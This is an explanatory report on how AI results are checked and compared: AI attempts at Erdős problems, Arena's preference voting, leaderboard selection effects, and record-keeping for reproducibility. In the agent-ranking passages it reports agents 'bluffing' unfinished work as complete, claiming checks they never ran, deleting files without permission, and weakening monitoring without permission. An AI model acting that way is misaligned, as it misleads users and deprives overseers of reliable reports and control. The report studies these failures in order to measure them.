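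Participants also contacted Carl Pomerance, who had published a related paper in 2015. On January 11 he replied that a modification of his argument should give a similar result, using a lemma identical to one in the AI's proof. He then wrote a note that went slightly further. Barreto, also one of Feng's co-authors, stresses that the AI's solutions to this problem and three others closely follow earlier human arguments. So the proof was new as far as anyone could tell, but most of its main ideas were already known. A referee would have had to know Pomerance's paper to see this.

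Sothanaphan, a software engineer, wrote up the proof with a lot of help from ChatGPT and added an account of who had done what. Barreto had run the models, Boris Alexeev had used Aristotle to simplify the proof, KoishiChan had searched the literature, and Tao had suggested improvements. The headline "AI solves Erdős problem" would be fair but would omit most of these contributions.

A panel could have done the same work if asked, and some people on the thread, such as Tao and Bloom, are the sort of experts an organizer would appoint. KoishiChan probably isn't, since organizers don't usually invite people known only by a username. KoishiChan was valuable because of a public record of successful searches on the site.

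### How can anyone tell whether a question is open?

Bubeck and colleagues explain that, in practice, "open" on the site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. The label is therefore only as reliable as that search.

After the October results, Bloom, Tao and others began posting unsuccessful AI searches on the threads. Bubeck and colleagues call these a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution. For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 listed problems already have a published solution, and that a search finds 70% of those solutions. After one search, 30 of the 930 problems still marked "open", or about 3%, have a published solution. A second search that is just as good and fails independently would reduce this to 9 of 909, or about 1%. But two searches with the same model are not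 independent, because the model may miss a paper both times if it handles the paper's language or vocabulary badly.

The numbers in that example are invented, but searches do miss a lot. Two months after Sawhney and Sellke's search, Feng and colleagues found eight more "open" problems with solutions in the literature. Six are numbered below 1,000, so they were probably on the site when GPT-5 went through it.

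Old solutions to Erdős problems get lost in several ways. A 1981 paper answers Problem 1089 in a passing remark, and its authors don't seem to have realized they had resolved a question of Erdős's. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to Problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 test for selecting China's Olympiad team. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that most Erdős problems are isolated questions without broader implications. A solution to an obscure one is rarely worth submitting to a journal, and later papers rarely cite it, so there may be no references that lead to it.

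A question may also be open only because few people have looked at it, as on UQ. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they settled had been open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

### Why Tao's wiki doesn't give a success rate

In early 2026 Tao started a community wiki to track AI's contributions to the Erdős problems. Scientific American reported that by mid-February the wiki showed AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October, mostly by finding old solutions.

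The wiki is a good place to find out what AI has contributed, but it can't show how often AI succeeds. Any new result on it is provisional. People announced AI solutions to Problems 281, 333 and 1026 as new and later found earlier solutions in the literature.

Failed attempts are also missing, because nobody has to post them. Barreto and Price tried problems in batches and learned to present them to GPT-5.2 as easier than they were, because the model made little progress when told that the answer was unknown. A hundred successes could come from 200 attempts (a 50% success rate) or from 20,000 (0.5%). Adamczewski and Bloom describe announcements that leave out the number of attempts as "a numerator without a denominator". They add that people often don't disclose what a solution cost or how much a mathematician guided the model.

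The problems also vary enormously in difficulty, so the number solved is not very informative. It gives the unit distance conjecture the same weight as a question that can be answered with one remark from 1981. Bloom had criticized the use of his site as a benchmark for this reason. Many of the problems that AI had solved were obscure and had been forgotten until the site revived them, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, that had been the subject of many papers.

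Collecting papers instead of forum posts doesn't solve the problem. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists open problems, many from Bloom's site, that mathematicians claim in preprints to have settled with AI. It presents the list as evidence of the kinds of claims people make, not as a definitive count of open problems AI has solved.

### Counting the failures too

Feng and colleagues' screening has the denominator that the wiki lacks. It covered all 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open in early December 2025. Aletheia tried every one and used its own verifier to discard answers that looked wrong. People then graded the rest:

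| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's verifier | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Correct for some reading of the problem | 63 |
| Correct for the intended reading | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

The largest relative drop after the verifier's stage was from 63 proofs to 13. The other 50 were mathematically sound but answered questions that Erdős hadn't meant to ask. A referee who compared each proof with the literal wording of the problem could have passed all 63.

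Most of these misreadings came from terms with more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's site explains which conventions it uses, but nobody had given Aletheia that information. In other cases, the site or Erdős himself had made a mistake. The site's wording of Problem 75 matched a 1995 paper by Erdős word for word, and Aletheia solved that version correctly. Outside experts noticed that the paper had misstated the problem, which Erdős had stated correctly in two other papers.

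Checking whether solutions were new took longer than checking whether they were right. The team at one point counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as they searched the literature and circulated their work privately among outside experts. So appointed reviewers can catch old results too, if they have the time and know whom to ask, though they may still miss some. Feng and colleagues warned that their count of new solutions was at best an upper limit. The February paper listed five new solutions and eight old ones, while Quanta Magazine reported four new and nine old in August 2026.

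Saying that Aletheia solved 13 of 700 problems, or 1.9%, would be misleading even with the denominator, because in five of the 13 cases it had only found the published answer. Five solutions were new, which is 0.7% of 700, but nobody read the 488 answers that the verifier rejected, and some may have been correct. Three of the five new solutions settled only part of a problem, and the team's experts thought none of the five would merit a research paper by itself.

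In May 2026, another DeepMind team tried all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers and others had by then written in Lean, and reported solving nine. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, because some were parts or variants of the same one, and that only four of the seven problems were unambiguously resolved.

Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, deals with uneven difficulty by leaving out the easy problems. Bloom chose only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if it came from a person. He calls this a very personal judgment, and the list reflects his interests. Seven of the problems, for example, are about Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which every pair has a different sum), so one new insight into these sets might solve several problems at once.

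| Record | What was tried | What AI solved |
|---|---|---|
| Tao's wiki, October 2025 to February 2026 | Unknown | About 100 with AI help, mostly by finding old solutions |
| Feng and colleagues, December 2025 | All 700 problems listed as open | 13, of which 5 seemed new |
| Another DeepMind team, May 2026 | 353 formal statements | 9 statements, unambiguously resolving 4 problems |
| FrontierMath Erdős, September 2026 | 68 conjectures chosen for their interest and difficulty | 2, both by GPT-6 Astra |

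The success rates in the lower rows look similar, at 2.5% for the DeepMind team and 3% for GPT-6 Astra, but Astra's problems were much harder. Astra's 3% on Bloom's selection also doesn't estimate how it would do on the site's other open problems.

Astra also disproved Problem 1, which dates from 1931 and was probably Erdős's longest-standing open problem. It concerns sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which no two different selections of numbers have the same total. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, where *n* is the size of the set, and Astra showed that no fixed fraction works. Adamczewski and Bloom left this result out of the score because it cost $405, over the fixed budget of $300 per problem. The test had let Astra overspend because it calculated spending with a cheaper model's prices, as Astra's weren't yet public.

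They reported it separately, together with two more conjectures that Astra proved in further attempts. Computing for all five solutions cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 each, compared with about $10,000 each for the two in the main test. The extra attempts included 172 on 56 conjectures that Astra never solved. On a site where people post only what works, a reader would see the five solutions without those 172 failed attempts.

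### Lists go out of date

Anyone who builds a test from open problems has to keep checking that the problems are still open. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) combines 12,151 problem records from 62 collections, including Bloom's. It labels 51% of the records "open". Another 46% are "unassessed" because the source doesn't indicate whether the problem is still open. An "open" label means only that the source listed the problem as open on a certain date.

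They also built a benchmark with two parts, one for problems still open and one for problems that people or AI systems had solved in 2026. Although they had assembled the list carefully, they had to correct six of the 90 problems (nearly 7%) when they reviewed an early version. Four of the "open" problems had been settled in 2026. One of the "newly solved" problems had an answer in the older literature, and someone had refuted the supposed solution to another.

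A misstated problem can do as much damage as an outdated label. If Lean accepts a proof of a problem that is still open, Yao and colleagues review the wording before they claim a discovery, because they think a mistake in the statement is the more likely explanation. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection that supplied many of the Lean statements for both benchmarks, suggests a way to catch such mistakes earlier. The collection includes easy special cases and variants of its open problems, and if someone disproves one that should be true, a definition is probably wrong.

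A public discussion that helps mathematicians check whether a problem is solved can also spoil the problem for testing models that can read the discussion. A DeepMind system solved Problem 152, and the problem's page and forum thread link to the proof. Yao and colleagues gave the problem to seven models without access to recent material, and all 28 attempts failed. With the live web, 11 of 14 attempts succeeded, each after the model had opened the page or the thread.

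### When the experts leave

The Erdős community worked well when each claim got a few attentive readers. Bloom says many people who now use AI lack the background to verify its output. They post papers of 100 to 200 pages in which an AI found, checked and wrote up the proof, but "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it". Nobody on an open site has a duty to read such a paper, so it may never get a verdict.

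Contributors without training can still produce useful work. Price says he doesn't understand enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets from language models. With Barreto's help, he found mathematicians who were willing to check them, and in May 2026 he and Barreto became co-authors, with Tao and others, of a paper resolving Problem 1196. Bloom was surprised that, until the unit distance result that month, most of the new solutions had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models rather than from AI companies. A panel that accepted submissions only from established researchers would have missed these solutions. But Price's solutions could be relied on only after experts had checked them.

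The site depends on a small number of such people. Tao tested van Doorn's argument, vouched for the record of Problem 728 and started the wiki. By August 2026 he had stepped away from the community to get work done. Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped working on them because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. Bloom can't replace people who leave, as an organization with a budget could replace a referee, and can only hope that someone equally good joins.

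### Would this work outside mathematics?

UQ's answers are also on public pages where anyone can comment, but some waited ten months without a verdict, while Barreto received a correction within hours. One likely reason is that the Erdős problems are mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, so a regular visitor can judge claims on many of them. UQ's questions come from sites on subjects as different as theoretical computer science and science fiction, so someone who can recognize a forgotten novel has little reason to come back for a question about random matrices.

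Old answers are also unusually valuable in mathematics, because a correct proof from 1961 still settles any question it covers. In medicine, an old trial may have used a different dose or different patients, so people may disagree about whether it applies. Mathematicians can usually settle what a question means by agreeing on a more exact statement, as they did for Problem 728, but agreeing on an exact version of "does this treatment work?" would be much harder.

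Existing collections of open problems are heavily weighted toward mathematics, which accounts for 93% of the records in OpenFrontiers. Physics has 339 records, computer science 285 and machine learning 70, and no other field has more than 36. This partly reflects where Yao and colleagues looked, but it also suggests that few other fields keep public lists of precisely worded questions. The closest example from another field in their collection is a catalogue of 114 open problems in quantum mechanics whose entries have been checked against the literature.

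Biology's closest equivalent to the Erdős threads is probably PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on published papers. Its users have found many duplicated or altered images, which other readers can confirm by comparing the pictures. Such evidence is often enough to show that a paper is unreliable, but finding the correct result usually requires repeating the experiment.

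## What do users' votes measure when there is no single right answer?

Commenters on the Erdős Problems site can settle whether a proof is valid, but people may never agree on which of two decent literature summaries is better, even after discussion. Voting sites instead ask many people which answer they prefer and rank the models by the votes.

The best-known voting site is Arena, which started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and has also been called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a request and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor picks one answer, calls it a tie or rejects both, and then sees the models' names. The request can be anything from a bug fix to a wedding speech, and nobody has to write an answer key. In June 2026, Arena counted more than 82 million votes.

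### How votes become scores

A simple count of wins would favor models that happened to face weak opponents. To correct for this, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model a score, *R*, and assumes that the chance of a voter preferring model A to model B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

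A program finds the scores that make the actual votes most likely. The number 400 sets the scale, as in chess ratings. Voters are expected to prefer the higher-scoring model 64% of the time when the gap is 100 points, 76% when it is 200 points, and 91% when it is 400 points.

The gaps at the top are much smaller than that. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), published Arena's general ranking for November 16–22, 2026, which included these models:

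| Rank | Model | Developer | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1527 ±10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1520 ±5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1513 ±9 | 5,555 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1511 ±6 | 16,158 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1503 ±9 | 5,216 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1503 ±3 | 84,188 |

The leader was 24 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, so the formula gives

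1 / (1 + 10^((1503 − 1527) / 400)) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.06)) ≈ 0.53

About 53 out of 100 people comparing the two would prefer the leader's answer. Given the uncertainty in both scores, the figure is probably between 52 and 55.

On November 17, Epoch AI reported that Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied for first on its index, which combines many benchmarks. But on Arena's general list, Fable 5.2 was seventh, tied with the older Opus 4.6, and no OpenAI model was in the top ten.

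The gap between Fable 5.2's benchmark results and its seventh place on Arena's general list may come from what people ask. If two models both answer an everyday question correctly, voters choose by tone, length or layout, and the stronger model gets no credit for being able to answer harder questions. Fable 5.2 came first that week on Arena's lists for building web pages and for agent work, where extra ability is probably easier to notice. Chance may also have played a part, since its general score was within the margin of error of third place. Seventh place is therefore weak evidence that benchmarks overstate what Fable 5.2 can do. Someone who mainly wants help with email might still reasonably care more about the votes than the benchmarks.

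A single score also hides differences among voters. If people prefer one model for writing code and another for writing letters, the overall ranking depends on how many voters came for each task.

### Researchers as voters

Arena lets anyone vote. This works less well for a question like why large RNA molecules are hard to characterize for use in drugs, because most people couldn't tell a good answer from a fluent bad one. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SciArena* for such questions, with researchers as the voters.

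When a researcher asked a question, SciArena searched a large database of scientific papers and gave the same 30 passages to two models. Each model wrote a long answer with citations. Software then removed bold text, bullet points and other formatting so it wouldn't influence the vote. Because both models received the same passages, the votes measured how well the models used the literature, not how well they found it.

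The first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications. They had an hour of training, according to *SciArena* (2025), a post by the Allen Institute for AI, which hosted the site. By January 2026, Zhao and colleagues had 20,832 votes on 47 models. In only 587 of these votes (3%) did voters reject both answers.

The researchers agreed with one another fairly well. Ai2 reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.76 between different researchers and 0.91 between the same researcher's earlier and later judgments. They were more consistent with themselves than with each other, which suggests that some of their disagreement came from different needs or tastes rather than carelessness. But agreement doesn't show that the preferred answer was true, because two researchers can both be impressed by a claim that neither has checked.

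Voters also left 985 written explanations. Ai2 grouped the reasons by theme:

| Reason for preferring an answer | Share of reasons |
|---|---|
| Quality of citations | 23.4% |
| Completeness and depth | 19.1% |
| Directly answering the question | 16.3% |
| Structure and readability | 13.2% |
| Factual accuracy | 5.0% |
| Use of recent work | 4.8% |

The figure for accuracy may be low because the answers contained few errors or because voters did not notice them. Citation quality overlaps with accuracy because it includes whether the cited papers exist and address the question, which a voter can check in a minute or two.

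Automatic judges were poor substitutes for these voters. Zhao and colleagues asked models to predict which answer the researchers had preferred. The best, OpenAI's o3, was right 65.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Similar judges exceed 70% on general chat, according to Ai2. No judge could get every vote right, since the researchers sometimes disagreed with each other.

In July 2026, Arena nevertheless introduced AutoEval, which gives new models an automatic, calibrated rating while human votes accumulate. Two months later, Arena reported that language models acting as judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Calibration against human votes can correct for such a bias only if it is roughly the same across models.

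SciArena closed on July 15, 2026. Ai2's final count was 3,919 votes from 1,693 users, or about 2.3 votes each. Ai2 doesn't explain how this count relates to the larger total in the paper. The 102 recruited researchers cast more than 13,000 votes in the first four months, or over 127 each. If the final count covers only the public's votes, as seems likely, the recruited researchers cast most of the votes even though the platform was open to everyone.

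### Picking the best of 27

Hidden names stop voters from favoring a brand, but organizers and developers still decide which models people see and which scores become public. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined those decisions in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data on 2 million Arena comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and they disclosed this.

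"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticizes Chatbot Arena for letting some developers test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. In a single month before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 versions on the site.

Submitting several versions of a model and keeping only the highest score can raise that score even if the versions are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted one model twice and got scores of 1069 and 1054. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who keeps the higher score benefits from that noise. If Meta had entered 27 identical copies, each with a margin of error of ±10 points, the highest score would on average have been about 10 points too high.

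LMArena estimates a similar advantage, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It says that the paper's larger figures came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread, and that the advantage shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive. Eleven points would only shift an even split of votes to 52 to 48, but that matters near the top of a crowded ranking. In November 2026, it would have moved Claude Fable 5.2 from seventh to third.

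Choosing the best version is more defensible when the versions really differ. LMArena argued in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". But a version made to please voters may not be the one that people get. Meta's Llama 4 entry was an experimental model customized for human preference, and LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the publicly available version to the site.

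### Who gets the data

Developers can also learn from the requests and votes their models receive. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, compared with 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models together. LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because LMArena included models whose weights anyone can download, even if the training data and code are secret. Singh and colleagues listed those separately, at 29.7%. Adding the two groups gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

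Researchers tested how much Arena data could help a model by training one on increasing amounts of it. As the Arena share of the training data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence of how real people would vote.

That objection was fair in 2025, but Arena's own later work weakens it. In October 2026, Arena described training image models on 5 million of its votes, together with rewards for meeting written criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's live ranking of image generators. The result may not hold for text, and the written criteria may account for some of the gain, but training on Arena's votes can apparently move a model up Arena's rankings. This doesn't show that the model also gets better for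 people who don't use Arena. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had disappeared from new comparisons, although the official list of retired models had only 47. Retiring a model can affect other models' scores. Bradley–Terry connects models through shared opponents, so if most of an older model's opponents are gone, little evidence remains of how it compares with current models.

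### What has changed since

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out its rules as of April 30, 2026. They adopt some of what Singh and colleagues recommended:

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Developers get the results of unreleased versions privately and can withdraw a version |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Any developer can test several, if Arena has the capacity |
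| Retire open and closed models at the same rate | The rules list reasons for retiring a model but set no shares |
| Choose pairs mainly to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances, with more for new and leading ones |
| List every retired model | A public list records them |

Arena's rules also address lucky scores and customized models. If Arena tested a model before its release, the score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. A developer that wants a score before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ.

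Arena still hosts a lot of private testing. Its rules reserve at least 20% of comparisons for pairs of public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one. Arena still shares the conversations from those private tests with the models' developers.

In December 2025, Arena released the code that computes its rankings, and in April 2026 it released the history of its leaderboards. Its public vote data is less complete. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) used the latest public set of text votes it could get in September, which had 135,634 votes, all from April to July 2025.

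Since September 2025, Arena has sold detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. By June 2026, these sales were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026). In October, Arena announced that it had raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

Arena now earns money from the developers it ranks. Its rules let it decide, among other things, how many private versions it has room for, which models appear more often and when to retire one. A company with that discretion could favor a large customer without changing any votes. None of this is evidence that anyone can buy a higher score, and customers would have little use for a ranking that people thought was for sale.

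### How many votes would it take to cheat?

Voters can have an interest in which model wins. A group that wants to promote a model could learn to recognize its answers, perhaps by asking a question that it answers in a distinctive way, and then vote for it whenever it appears.

The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough idea of how much effort a group would need to raise a model's score. If Claude Fable 5.2 had won half of its 5,216 votes against equally strong opponents, gaining 24 points would mean raising its win rate to 53.5%, which would take about 390 extra wins. If it appeared in one comparison out of 25, the group would have to start nearly 10,000 conversations to cast those votes. That would be a lot of work for a few fans, but much less for someone with a program and many accounts.

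New models are easier targets than established ones because they have fewer votes. Claude Opus 4.6 had more than 84,000, so the same gain would take about 6,200 extra wins. The calculation assumes that nobody notices, but Arena could look for accounts that always favor one developer, or for hundreds of similar requests on the same day. The calculation isn't evidence that anyone has tried this, but it is a reason to treat a narrow lead based on a few thousand votes with some suspicion. SciArena's recruited researchers would have been much harder to impersonate, which is one advantage of knowing who the voters are.

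### From votes to records of work

Few people would have two agents do the same long job just to compare the results. In June 2026, Arena launched a ranking of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as web search and a command line. It doesn't use pairwise votes. Arena (2026) explains that each user works with one randomly assigned model, and that the ranking combined five signals from these sessions:

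| Signal | What counts in the agent's favor |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user marks the task as a success |
| Praise and complaints | The user's messages contain more praise than complaints |
| Response to corrections | The user accepts the agent's fix |
| Recovery from errors | The agent needs few further commands after one fails |
| Invented tools | The agent doesn't try to use a tool that doesn't exist |

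Random assignment makes the comparison fair because it gives each model a similar mix of users and tasks. If people could choose their model, experienced programmers might prefer one and give it harder tasks, which would lower its success rate. Arena compares each model's average result with the average across all models. For example, if users confirmed success on 60% of tasks overall and on 68% with one model, that model's net improvement on this signal would be 8 percentage points.

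The ranking covers a lot of real work. In one week Arena recorded 160,480 tasks, including about 28,000 that involved writing code, and by August 13 it had recorded almost 1.8 million sessions with 49 models. Arena revised the signals and their definitions in November, so scores from before and after aren't directly comparable.

The last two signals come from the agent's own commands, so they don't depend on what the user thinks. The first three depend on the user's judgment, and users can approve work that has hidden faults. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present it as complete, which it calls "bluffing". If the user doesn't notice, the bluff could earn a confirmed success and some praise.

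In October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index to measure how often agents act against their users' intentions. It compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored among the highest, and newer generations did better than older ones. But even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

Session records are better than votes for finding this kind of failure. If an agent says it ran the tests, the log of its commands will show whether it did, even if the user never asked. The log can't show whether the tests were any good, or whether a business plan the agent wrote would work.

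*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling of results in 1.8% of a separate collection of coding sessions. Agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of the sessions, which may include some of the same ones. The study couldn't reliably compare the models because they had worked on different, non-random sets of tasks, a problem that random assignment avoids.

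### Style, length and truth

Voters in a chat can also reward things that have little to do with substance, such as length, bold headings and emojis. One remedy is to remove the formatting, as SciArena did. Another is to estimate the effect of style and subtract it. Zhao and colleagues added style to the Bradley–Terry model by replacing the score gap with

(R_A − R_B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

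where "style" might be the length of the answer. The program estimates γ from the votes, along with the scores. If people generally choose longer answers, γ is positive, and a model gets less credit for winning with a much longer one. The adjusted scores estimate which model people would prefer if both answers were the same length.

Subtracting the effect of length can overcorrect, because it also removes some credit for being thorough. SciArena's voters gave completeness and depth as the second most common reason for their choices, and a more complete answer is usually longer. Arena, which offers its own style correction, argues that rewarding style isn't wrong, because communicating well is part of a good answer. It is more worried that a polished answer will hide factual errors.

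In July 2026, Arena began checking for those errors directly. A program splits each answer into claims and keeps those that can be verified on the web. Agents with search tools then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the answer with the higher average wins the comparison. An optional version of the ranking combines these results with people's votes, giving accuracy a weight of 25% by default. The votes are still needed because a model could avoid false claims by refusing to answer.

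Arena checked more than 2 million claims. In its general text comparisons, 87% were true, and answers contained five claims on average. If errors were independent of one another, about half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one false one:

1 − 0.87^5 ≈ 0.50

Errors probably cluster in some answers, so the true share may be lower. But false claims are clearly common enough to give voters many chances to catch them, and judging by the votes, they often don't. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between a model's preference score and its accuracy score, and called the two "largely orthogonal". Most of the best-liked models lost points as accuracy counted for more. Claude models were generally more popular, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more accurate.

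A large number of honest votes is good evidence that Arena's visitors preferred one model's answers to another's for the requests they brought. Often it is also evidence that the answers were useful. Someone who asks for a wedding speech knows whether they would be happy to give it, and someone who asks for a small program can run it. But a person who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together usually doesn't know the answer, and may prefer a confident wrong reply to a hesitant correct one.

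Arena's accuracy check helps with the medicines because reliable sources cover them. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines a factual claim as one that can be verified using credible sources on the internet. No such source exists for the answer to an unsolved question, so UQ asks reviewers whether an answer is correct rather than whether they like it.

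## How can an outsider trace a result and repeat it?

When an answer on UQ carries the label "Verified", a visitor has to decide how far to trust a review by people they have never met. For that they need the answer's provenance, which for an unsolved question consists of three records:

| Record | What it should hold |
|---|---|
| Question | The exact wording and any later changes, the source, the date, and evidence that the question is open, such as dated searches that found no answer |
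| Answer | The full answer, the exact version of the model, the full prompt, the tools it could use, the number of attempts, the date, and any human help |
| Verdict | Who judged the answer, what they know about the field, what interest they have in the outcome, what they checked, and when |

UQ's submission form asks for the system, its base model and the full prompt, which is only part of the answer record.

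### One imagined submission

Suppose a company announces that its model has answered a question from 2014 about whether copies of a certain shape can cover a floor without gaps. The model's answer is yes, with a block of 36 tiles that repeats forever. An open platform shows the block with the label "Verified".

In 2015, the person who asked the question added a comment ruling out mirror images of the shape. The model's block includes mirror images, so it solves an easier problem, but readers can't see this without the question record. They also can't tell whether anyone searched for earlier solutions, and the same block may be in a thesis from 2019.

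The block is just as good without the answer record, but the company is also making a claim about its model. The company may have run the model 400 times, then had a staff geometer pick the most promising attempt and tell the model how to finish it. Or the model may have found the thesis by searching the web. Someone deciding whether to use the model on their own problem would want to know which happened, and participants on the Erdős Problems site have argued over the same point.

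Without the verdict record, "Verified" could mean either that a specialist calculated every angle exactly or that one of the company's employees looked at the picture, which wouldn't show a gap a thousandth of a tile wide.

### Why a repeat may give a different result

Even with all three records, an outsider who runs the model again may not get the same answer. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and on a hard question this can decide whether they succeed. If a model finds the block of tiles on 1% of its attempts, a company that tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of finding it at least once:

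1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

An outsider who tries once has a 99% chance of failing, even if the company told the truth, so one failed rerun is almost no evidence against the original result. A fair repeat needs about as many attempts as the company made, and the outsider may not be able to afford that many.

The model may also have changed. Developers can update or withdraw a model they host on their own computers, and its name doesn't always identify the version. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public database of test results whose guide tells contributors to use developers' own names for their models. OpenAI's "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" includes a date, but Google's "gemini-2.5-pro" does not. If Google changed the model and kept the name, a record with only that name wouldn't show which version had produced the answer. Models with downloadable weights avoid this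 problem because anyone can keep a copy.

Having the same weights isn't always enough either. Batzner and colleagues reran three downloadable models on fourteen tests and compared the scores, question by question, with published records from HELM, an evaluation project that began at Stanford. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed, and random sampling could explain the rest. Other differences weren't due to chance. On one test, the published answers from the model Pythia were blank and had scored zero, but the model wrote answers when the team ran it. On another, the two runs used different questions because the software had ordered the rows of data differently.

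These conditions were favorable because anyone can download the models, the recipe was published, and a program can score the answers. The team could find the blank answers because HELM had published individual answers as well as averages. If a platform stores only a label or a total, outsiders cannot find such a fault.

A repeat with web search may succeed only because the company's solution is online by then and the model finds it. Something similar happened with Erdős Problem 152, which Yao and colleagues' models solved only when they could search the live web. Anyone rerunning a solved question therefore needs to block pages published since the first run. Even then, a newer model may have seen the solution in training.

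### Checking the answer without the model

An outsider can recheck an answer without repeating the run or using the model. A program could take the coordinates of the 36 tiles and test whether they fit together. It would give the same result in ten years, when the company may have withdrawn the model. To recheck a formal proof, an outsider needs the exact statement, the proof and the right versions of Lean and its library, while a proof in ordinary language needs another mathematician to check it.

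A recheck can show that the block covers the floor, but not that the model found the block by itself or could do anything similar again. That may not matter to a mathematician who wants to use the result, but a customer comparing models needs a rerun, or at least a full log of the original run.

Losing the model matters less for an unsolved question than for an exam score, because a correct answer to an open question is useful whoever or whatever produced it. A score of 48% measures the model and has little use apart from it.

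Exam scores can also be rechecked if someone has kept the models' individual answers. When FutureHouse found doubtful answers in the key to Humanity's Last Exam, anyone with the models' answers could have corrected the key and regraded the stored answers instead of running every model on the exam again.

### A common format for results

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched Every Eval Ever in February 2026 to collect such records in one place. Contributors convert results from papers, leaderboards and evaluation software into one format, which has fields for who ran the test, which model they used, how they accessed it, its settings and what the score means. They can also add a file with every prompt and answer. According to the coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, the database has about 229,000 results for more than 22,000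 models.

A common format matters because scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from different measurements. Meta's LLaMA 65B model has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, because two evaluation programs ran the test differently. Every Eval Ever records both scores with the program that produced each one.

Nobody can alter a record once the maintainers have accepted it. To correct one, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one gets a note pointing to it. If a result was faulty from the start, the maintainers mark it as retracted and give a reason, but leave it in place so that people can still reproduce earlier analyses that used it. When a model's developers contest a result, the maintainers mark it as disputed and invite them to submit another result, but don't decide which is right. As of the paper, nobody had disputed a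 record, so this procedure was untested.

The database's automatic check only confirms that the required fields are present and have the right type, and warns of likely duplicates. It doesn't run the test again, so readers have to trust the reported score. Contributors can also leave many fields empty, and 98% of the results lack the name of the service that ran the model. Batzner and colleagues chose to accept incomplete records because a stricter rule would have excluded most existing results.

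Permanent records with linked corrections would work well for unsolved questions, whose status changes. Barreto's claim to have solved Problem 333 could stay in the database, with a later record pointing to Erdős's 1977 paper. Keeping conflicting results side by side would work less well. Both MMLU scores can be right because they come from different procedures, but if the database holds two opposite verdicts on a proof, someone still has to find out which is wrong.

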